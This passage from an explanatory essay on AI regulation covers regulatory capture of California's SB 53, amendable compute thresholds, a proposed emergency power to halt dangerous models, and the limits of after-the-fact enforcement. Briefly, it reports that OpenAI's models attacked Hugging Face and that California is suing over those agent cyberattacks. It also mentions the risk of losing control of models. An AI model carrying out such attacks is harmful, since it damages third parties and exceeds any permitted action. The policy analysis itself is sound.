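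Companies can also shape the rules in their favour, which is called regulatory capture. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying and dropped provisions on liability. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked for a stronger version after its own models attacked Hugging Face. A company's position on a law doesn't prove that the law is good or that it has been captured. Whom the law would burden most is more informative. McCandlish said that a 10^25 threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. That counts against a simple charge of self-interest, but outsiders can't check the claim while most developers keep their computing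 figures secret.

Ignorance and capture are reasons to make rules easy to change, as well as to have fewer of them. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without passing a new Act, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. But a company that expects the rules to change may put off an expensive safeguard, and each revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence them.

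A government can also keep a general power for cases that its detailed rules miss, much as courts fill the gaps in a contract. California's experts recommend letting state officials halt a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The power has no numerical threshold, so a developer can't train a model to stay just below one. But the developer can't be sure in advance what would count as grounds for an order, and officials could use the power too readily or be too afraid of the company's lawyers to use it at all.

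These proposals were not yet law in early December 2026. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin expects both the incoming governor and the legislature to support them, and thinks a court challenge is a bigger danger than Congress overriding them. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the cyberattacks, and the case could establish whether a developer is responsible for what its agents do, even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

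Enforcement after the fact suits harms that people can repair or compensate for. Volkswagen's cars polluted the air for more than six years before the company admitted why, and the penalties couldn't undo the illnesses the pollution caused. If a harm would be irreversible, a regulator needs limits that apply beforehand, even if those limits are crude and sometimes stop something safe.

Courts can help only people who are allowed to bring a case. The EU initially let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in its road test. Paris, Brussels and Madrid argued that this weakened the limit unlawfully, and a court agreed in 2018. The EU's highest court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it never decided whether they were correct. Illinois has similarly left enforcement of its AI law to the attorney general, so a resident who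 believes a developer has broken its safety promises can complain but can't sue under that law.
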